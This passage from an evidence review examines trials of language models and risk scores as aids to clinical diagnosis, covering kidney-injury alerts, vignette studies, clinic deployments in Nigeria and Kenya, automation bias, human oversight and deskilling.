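| Vignettes with potentially unsafe answers | 18 of 22 | 5 of 22 |

This was not a randomised trial. All 14 fellows answered the vignettes alone, waited 72 hours, and then answered the same ones again with ChatGPT's output beside the case. Some of the improvement may come from the second attempt itself, because the fellows could have remembered the cases, looked something up or asked a colleague in the meantime. A group that repeated the vignettes without ChatGPT would have shown how much. The fellows' lower ratings of mental effort are also hard to attribute to ChatGPT, since a familiar case takes less effort anyway.

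The gain was larger on complex vignettes (24.5 points) than on typical ones (11.2 points). Practice alone could also produce that pattern, because the harder cases left more room for improvement. But a rise of nearly 18 points in accuracy is a lot to attribute to practice, so ChatGPT probably helped.

The figures on safety are much weaker. According to the article, the researchers wrote 18 of the 22 vignettes so that a misreading could lead to unsafe advice. The article also says that unaided fellows gave unsafe answers on 18 vignettes. This could be a coincidence, but the second figure may be a count of the vignettes written to be risky rather than those answered unsafely, in which case the fall from 18 to 5 would compare two different things. The count is also by vignette, so it does not show whether one fellow or all 14 gave an unsafe answer.

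The drop in omissions is less certain than the article suggests. If ChatGPT removed four omissions and introduced none, an exact paired test on the vignettes gives a p-value of 0.125. The article reports 0.01 but doesn't describe its calculation in enough detail to explain the difference.

### A kidney warning that did not prevent kidney injury

A trial at the University of Chicago used ESTOP-AKI, a score that estimates a patient's risk of AKI of stage 2 or worse from laboratory results and vital signs. The score is calculated by gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Unlike a language model, ESTOP-AKI produces only a number and cannot explain why a patient is at risk, list possible causes or answer a question.

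The machine learning risk score predicts acute kidney injury well. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, tested it on about 500,000 admissions to six hospitals and found that it could raise an alert nearly a day and a half before the injury. That should leave time to prevent some of the damage.

In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) tested early consultation in 180 inpatients who had a raised score but no recognised AKI. They randomly assigned 89 patients to an early consultation, in which a nephrologist assessed the patient within six hours and advised the treating team on fluids, blood flow to the kidneys, drugs, minerals, nutrition and further tests. The other 91 received usual care, in which a nephrologist became involved only if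 a problem developed.

| Outcome | Early consultation (89) | Usual care (91) |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak change in creatinine over seven days | +0.05 mg/dL | −0.03 mg/dL |
| Any AKI | 37 (42%) | 33 (36%) |
| AKI of stage 2 or 3 | 17 (19%) | 12 (13%) |
| Dialysis during the hospital stay | 3 | 2 |
| Death in hospital | 8 | 6 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. After adjustment for risk, creatinine peaked 0.08 mg/dL higher with early consultation. The standard error was 0.07, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 lower to 0.22 higher. A large average benefit is very unlikely, but the trial was too small to estimate effects on dialysis or death with much precision.

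The score worked about as well as expected. Of the patients it flagged, 16% developed AKI of stage 2 or worse, slightly more than the 12% the researchers had predicted. But the treating teams often did not follow the advice. Excluding recommendations on diet and minerals, they fully carried out 41% of the recommendations from early consultations, compared with 68% of those for usual-care patients. When the early consultation recommended stopping a drug, the teams stopped it in 19 of 56 cases. A doctor may well hesitate to stop a useful antibiotic while the patient's creatinine is still normal.

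Churpek and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that the advice may not work that early even if everyone follows it. Their trial cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Some patients may also have entered the trial too late for prevention, because 22 of them already had AKI on admission, hidden by a misleading baseline creatinine.

Prevention can work in other patients. Churpek and colleagues cite BigpAK-2, a trial of 1,180 people who had a raised marker of kidney stress in their urine after surgery. A package of care based on the KDIGO guideline reduced the rate of stage 2 or 3 AKI from 22.3% to 14.4%. The two groups received clearly different care, although staff completed the package for only 47% of the patients assigned to it, compared with 5% of the others.

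A correct warning helps only if an effective action follows. Suppose a score flags 100 patients, 16 of whom would develop serious AKI. If doctors act on half the warnings, and acting prevents a quarter of the injuries, two patients benefit (16 × 0.5 × 0.25). A trial would need about 10,000 patients to reliably detect that drop from 16 injuries to 14. Making the score more accurate would help little if doctors still acted on only half the warnings. Likewise, a language model that correctly suggests a blocked bladder in the invented case of the 74-year-old man helps him only if someone orders the scan and puts in the catheter.

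### The US trial of 2024 and later trials

The best-known trial of a language model as a diagnostic aid is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

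These figures are scores for reasoning, with points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. News reports often misread them as the share of patients diagnosed correctly. A model that writes everything out has an advantage under this scoring. The 92% comes from only three runs on six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, while the doctors wrote their own prompts. The model's lead over the doctors working without it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

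The effect of giving doctors GPT-4 was between 4 points worse and 8 points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers suggested that the doctors had not known how to prompt the model, and others have proposed that the doctors stuck with their first idea. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

Later trials have mostly found a benefit. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), doctors used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis. The trial tested two ways of working with it, and doctors did better with both than with conventional resources. The table compares these results with those of the US trial and REFINe. The last column shows how much of the gap between unaided doctors and the model the doctors closed when they used it.

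| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, adapted GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% | 47% or 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so the last column is only a rough guide. But changing how doctors worked with GPT-4 may have achieved about as much as using a newer model. In all three trials, doctors using the model scored lower than the model alone.

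Training is a popular remedy, and one trial seems to support it. Qazi and colleagues recruited 60 doctors in a lower-middle-income country for *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specified at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o and checking its output. Bentegeac and colleagues report results of 71.4% for doctors with access to the model and 42.6% for those without, which they take as support for preparing users.

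But every doctor in that trial received the training, and only access to the model was randomized. The trial is therefore good evidence that the model helped trained doctors, but only weak evidence that it helped because of the training. The unaided doctors also scored far lower than those in the US trial, which left more room for improvement. To test the effect of the training, researchers would have to give every doctor the model and randomize only who received the training.

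Models have also helped with decisions about treatment. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 US doctors, about three-quarters of them attending physicians, planned care for five written cases. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports that 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands also did better on written cases with GPT-4o.

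### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients lack the medical knowledge that helps doctors describe a problem or judge an answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people manage without it. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were considering.

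The trial randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers), or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

| Stage | Share naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|
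| Model alone, with the full scenario | 91–99%, depending on the model |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | Below 35% |

Much of the loss happened before the models gave their advice. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model away from other possibilities.

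Participants also missed relevant conditions when choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Participants therefore chose only slightly better than they would have at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of the brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

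Participants with a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds were 1.76 times as high. About 43% of all participants chose the right level of care, with no clear difference between the groups. The models alone chose the right level only 56.3% of the time, so even a perfect exchange of information would have left many people with the wrong advice about where to go.

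The scoring may overstate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, however many wrong ones came with it. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the scoring cannot explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than on their own, and giving people a chatbot still did not help them.

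Bean and colleagues then tried two tests without real users, and neither predicted these results well. They first gave the models 236 MedQA examination questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did, and their results did not show which scenarios real people would find hard.

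The participants were healthy people reading a description, and someone with real chest pain might ask more questions or panic. The trial also ran in autumn 2024, and its models now have much stronger successors, which might ask about missing symptoms more often. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users would benefit.

### Clinics in Nigeria and Kenya

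Few trials have tested language models during real care. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of these models that found only 19 randomised trials using real-world data. In an August commentary, Basu (2026), a physician in San Francisco, described the trials in live care as scarce and narrow.

For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria draft a care plan for each patient and then revise it, if they wished, after feedback from a language model. Clinic doctors examined and treated the same patients, then assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

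The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. On average, however, their plans did not come significantly closer to the doctors' diagnoses, and they did not detect significantly more of the conditions found in the laboratory tests. Unlike the doctors in REFINe, they changed their plans readily, but they had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones and accepted advice that matched the doctor's decision only slightly more often than advice that didn't.

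Academic doctors who later read a selection of the notes saw some improvement, especially in managing long-term risks. This may be a real benefit that the other measures missed, or the plans may have read better without being better for patients.

The Kenyan trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients afterwards. It took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care there. While an officer filled in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sent the entries to GPT-4o and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officer did not have to write a prompt and could ignore the advice.

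The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the tool. If it had randomized patients, officers could have applied what they learned from the AI to patients they treated without it, which would have blurred the comparison. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned them after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family doctors decided whether treatment had failed, for example because symptoms persisted or a diagnosis had been missed.

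Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, however, the estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77). This reversal can happen because some clinics had far more patients in one group than the other. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. If patients there did worse for reasons unrelated to the tool, they would have raised the AI group's overall failure rate.

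The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a reduction in treatment failures of nearly half. Agweyu and colleagues consider any benefit likely to be modest. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, so it had little room to improve the result within two weeks.

The tool did improve the notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 of them and found the diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate in the AI group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) had already covered 39,849 visits in the same network and, according to Agweyu and colleagues, found that the tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Several members of its team worked for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

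NIHR Birmingham BRC announced the result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But officers could copy the tool's text into their notes, so better notes may partly reflect better writing. The trial found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

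The clinical officers also did not use much of the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts, the most serious warnings, and rated 92% as safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28%.

The researchers found no harm they could attribute to the tool, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group went to hospital or died. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on such rare events, and the researchers decided not to extend it.

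## Human oversight: what is recommended and whether it works

Russ and colleagues conclude that language models may support doctors, but that doctors must check the output and remain responsible for every decision. The German Society of Internal Medicine largely agrees. In experiments, however, doctors often follow wrong advice from a model, including on tasks they usually get right without it. Oversight is also difficult because the doctors expected to check the models scored lower than the models in the Marburg study, averaging 49% compared with 90%.

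### The Marburg team's safeguards

Russ and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a doctor in charge. The first is that models still hallucinate, producing false or invented statements in fluent, persuasive language. The researchers think this may be a particular problem in complex, ambiguous or rare cases, where guideline knowledge may not be enough. The second is that a model is not in the room with the patient, so it cannot notice physical signs or how someone answers a question. It also has no empathy, which the researchers link to better outcomes and to patients following their treatment more closely.

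They recommend four safeguards:

- Models should only support doctors, for example by looking up knowledge, and their output should carry a clear label as AI-generated.
- Because companies keep changing their models, regular tests should compare the output with clinical guidelines, in a range of settings.
- Legal and ethical rules should govern the use of models, with particular attention to data protection.
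- Doctors should always oversee the output and bear ultimate responsibility for diagnosis and treatment.

The Marburg study did not test any of these recommendations. The researchers base them on other work, including the EU's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization. Their experience best supports the second, since several of their models had disappeared or changed by the time they tried new prompts. But a hospital would need a much longer test than theirs to detect a modest decline after an update.

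Labelling advice as AI-generated may not make doctors much more cautious. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, who rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. Labels still let doctors know what to check, and they matter for accountability.

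### The German Society of Internal Medicine

The German Society of Internal Medicine (DGIM), at whose congress the Marburg team ran its test, set out its position on 1 December 2026. Claus Vogelmeier, who chairs its commission on digital transformation, thinks it is still too risky to let AI make medical decisions without a doctor's control, or to use it in complex acute situations such as those in emergency departments. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *DGIM mahnt zu besonnenem Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) reports that he sees the most obvious potential in documentation. He thinks AI can already usefully draft doctors' letters, summarise findings and search guidelines, provided a doctor checks the result. For differential diagnosis and treatment planning, in his view, it may only offer an additional opinion, which a doctor must always check.

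The Marburg researchers named emergency departments among the places where fast answers might help most. The two positions conflict if a doctor there asks what to do for a patient whose potassium is rising, but not if the doctor only looks up a fact, such as the threshold for stage 3 kidney injury. In a busy department, a doctor can easily go from looking up a fact to asking what to do.

Vogelmeier also argues that accuracy in tests is not enough, and that a tool must demonstrably improve treatment, prevent errors and leave doctors more time to talk to patients. This is a demanding standard, since most trials so far have used written cases, and the large Kenyan trial found no clear benefit for patients. DGIM's *Von der Sprechstunde bis zur Krebsforschung* (2026) reports that Mina Luetkens, who runs a patients' organisation, warned at the same press conference that time saved on documentation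 does not automatically become time for conversation. Her warning is also a fair reply to Philipp Russ's hope that models will free doctors for human closeness.

Vogelmeier sees "extreme deficits" in doctors' knowledge of AI. He also thinks doctors will need to know more medicine from memory than before, so they can tell when a model invents findings or relies on an outdated guideline. Outdated advice is a real danger for AKI, because the new KDIGO guideline will replace the 2012 version, which models have had years to learn from and could still reproduce.

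### How often clinicians already consult AI

The best recent figures on how clinicians use AI come from a study of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions and cites medical literature. The study, led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, was published in *JAMA* in October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that the number of US clinicians using the platform each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period, about 950,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants sent it about 270 million questions. Only 13.9% of the questions were about diagnosis, so most of the research on how well models diagnose covers a small part of what doctors ask. About a third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management.

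Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions were outside the clinician's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). People look up what they don't know, so doctors often consult AI where they are least able to spot a mistake. Most of the Marburg visitors would be in that position with a kidney question.

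The study measured use, but not whether the answers were right or helped patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss doctors, reports that the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform.

Estimates of how many doctors use AI vary with the definition. OpenEvidence claimed that roughly 650,000 US doctors, almost two-thirds of the total, actively used its product, according to a May 2026 NBC News report that Currier quotes on an ethics blog. The *JAMA* study counted 556,200 physicians over two and a half years, so the company may have used a broader definition of a doctor or a user. An American Medical Association survey, cited by Spichak (2026), found that more than 80% of physicians use AI professionally, though not necessarily to ask about patients.

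### What the Marburg scores imply for checking

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A doctor who would get 49 right from memory compares each answer with their own, and the doctor's mistakes are independent of the model's. The doctor would know the right answer to about five of the ten questions the model got wrong, but would have a wrong answer in mind for about 46 of the 90 it got right. The table shows how these numbers change with the doctor's knowledge.

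| Doctor's accuracy alone | Only the doctor is right | Only the model is right | Doctor's share of these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 5 | 46 | 10% |
| 70% | 7 | 27 | 21% |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |

A doctor in the top row who overruled the model at every disagreement would reduce the final score from 90% to 49%. One who never overruled it would leave the score at 90% and add nothing. To improve on the model, the doctor has to be selective. Correcting five of the ten mistakes gains five points, but wrongly rejecting five of the 90 good answers loses them again. The better the model, the fewer good answers a doctor can afford to reject. (Counting answers ignores their consequences, of course, and catching one dangerous dose may be worth several needless changes.)

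Doctors could do better than this in practice. Recognising a sound answer is easier than recalling it, and doctors can look up what they have forgotten. They have also seen the patient. Their mistakes may overlap with the model's less than expected by chance, for example if models fail on problems that any doctor finds easy.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Inserting mistakes is the most direct test of a doctor's ability to catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. (Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.) All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's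 recommendations as well as their usual resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

| Measure | Sound advice throughout | Errors in three of six vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the harm from wrong advice, because the second group also received sound advice on three vignettes. If they did as well on those as the other group, they named the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the vignettes with wrong advice, 29 percentage points less than with sound advice. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises new research for doctors, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

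The doctors had time, training and reference works, and they rejected or ignored many of the errors but still missed many others. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a study of 223 health professionals found that correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without any.

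Lack of knowledge only partly explains why doctors miss a model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%. The radiologists were working in their own field, so a nephrologist might also miss some of a model's mistakes about kidneys.

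The mammogram figures do not transfer to kidney medicine. Rating an X-ray is a visual judgement that a reader cannot check with a calculation, but a doctor given the wrong stage for a kidney injury can find the mistake by dividing one creatinine value by another. Whether to give fluids is harder to check, and research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that people defer to AI more as checking gets harder.

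### Whether doctors and models make the same mistakes

A Spanish experiment measured how often doctors make the same mistakes as a model even when they cannot see its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. An assistant based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses. The doctor saw the suggestions on screen in randomly chosen consultations and did not see them in the rest.

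The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestions. The counts come from the paper, and the lower row is based on the assumption that the assistant was right in every consultation not listed as wrong.

| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor could not see it | Doctor could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |

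The left-hand column weakens the hope that doctors and models make different mistakes. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who didn't know its suggestion made the same mistake 40% of the time. This must be partly because both relied on the same conversation. In the invented case of the 74-year-old man, if the doctor never asked about trouble passing urine, the assistant would lack that clue too, and both might settle on dehydration.

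Seeing the suggestion raised agreement with it by about 16 points when it was wrong and 18 points when it was right. The increase for wrong suggestions could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the doctors showed little sign of telling good suggestions from bad. Health workers in the Nigerian trial had the same difficulty. In the REFINe trial of kidney cases, by contrast, doctors almost never replaced a correct first answer with a bad suggestion from GPT-5. They entered their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, which may have protected them because changing an answer takes a deliberate decision. However, the trial did not compare this with showing the advice first.

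The Spanish doctors did better with the assistant, even though they copied some of its mistakes. After adjustment, they listed the right diagnosis among their first three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The assistant helped most on the hardest cases, but on the easiest the doctors did about 8 points worse with it. Cusacovich and colleagues sorted the cases by how well the unaided doctors had done, which exaggerates this pattern because some cases will have looked hard or easy by luck. The unaided doctors could not look anything up, the researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, and only 13 of the 260 consultations concerned kidney disease.

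Evidence from real care also suggests that doctors do not simply copy chatbots. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. The classifier did hardly better than chance, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does not show how the doctors would have responded to a bad assessment.

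### Looking up the answer

Doctors have limited time in vignette trials, but on a ward they can look up the guideline. This is the strongest objection to the Marburg scores, because most of the visitors' mistakes concerned facts that can be found in a few minutes. But a model that answers in half a minute saves little time if the doctor then spends five minutes checking the answer.

Citations can shorten the search if they are real. GPT-5 invented or misrepresented a third of its references in the orthopaedic examination, but platforms that retrieve published articles before answering do much better. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 questions. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three with errors of attribution. They did not test whether the articles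 supported the answers. According to the editorial published with the *JAMA* study, a reference does not guarantee that the platform has interpreted the article correctly or that the article applies to the patient.

Emrah Hircin, editor-in-chief of the medical reference service AMBOSS, told the German society's press conference that a medical AI should show what its answer is based on and disclose when its sources are not sufficient. With a link to the right table, a doctor could check an answer about the stage of AKI in seconds. But this only works if doctors open the link, and a long list of genuine references can look convincing even when they don't.

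### False details in the case itself

The information a model receives can also mislead it. In *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), which Russ and colleagues cite on hallucination, Omar and colleagues wrote 300 vignettes and put one invented detail into each, such as a laboratory test, a physical sign or a disease that does not exist. They counted how often six models elaborated on the detail as if it were real. In the kidney case, this would be like adding a high level of a made-up blood marker and getting back an explanation of what the level means.

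Across models and settings, 50–82% of responses accepted a false statement about the patient. A prompt that warned the models about unreliable information lowered the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. It was also one of the four models that answered every Marburg question correctly, so a model can score perfectly on a knowledge test and still accept a false statement about the patient about half the time. The models in that study are now old, and real records rarely contain tests that do not exist. Ordinary errors, such as a creatinine value from the wrong patient, are more common and more plausible, which could make them harder for a model to detect.

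Doctors have an advantage here because they can see the patient. A doctor who has just emptied a full urine bag knows that a recorded output of zero must be wrong. However, this helps only when the doctor checking the answer has examined the patient and the false detail concerns something visible, unlike a creatinine level. In the Spanish consultations, the doctors could question and examine the simulated patient freely, and they still often agreed with a wrong suggestion.

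Overall, the evidence supports human oversight as a way to catch some mistakes, but not as a guarantee. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality similarly writes that keeping a human in the loop relies on people being effective and consistent reviewers of AI output, "an assumption that does not always hold true".

### Loss of skill

Oversight also depends on doctors keeping the knowledge they need to check a model. The best-known evidence that routine use of AI could erode this knowledge comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced a system for highlighting possible growths on the screen. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 done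 without the system in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was not randomised. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from the earlier patients, and a change in workload could also have lowered detection.

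The system in Poland was not a language model, and finding a growth on a moving image takes sustained visual attention. Diagnosing AKI depends more on remembering facts and thinking of possible causes. Doctors might lose these abilities more slowly, or they might forget the facts quickly and relearn them just as quickly, as the Indian residents did after a half-hour lecture. The habit of asking about trouble passing urine may be harder to restore, because a doctor who has lost it has no reason to notice the loss.

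Young doctors have the most at stake. In the *JAMA* study, physicians within ten years of graduation used OpenEvidence about two and a half times as much as expected from their share of the workforce, and residents and fellows nearly twice as much. Unlike the Polish doctors, who already had a skill to lose, a resident who asks a model about every raised creatinine may never fully acquire one. The editorial leaves open whether ready-made summaries help young doctors learn or spare them the effort they need to learn to reason. At its April 2026 congress, the German society held a session on the subject, which DGIM (2026) listed in English as "Use It Or Lose It".
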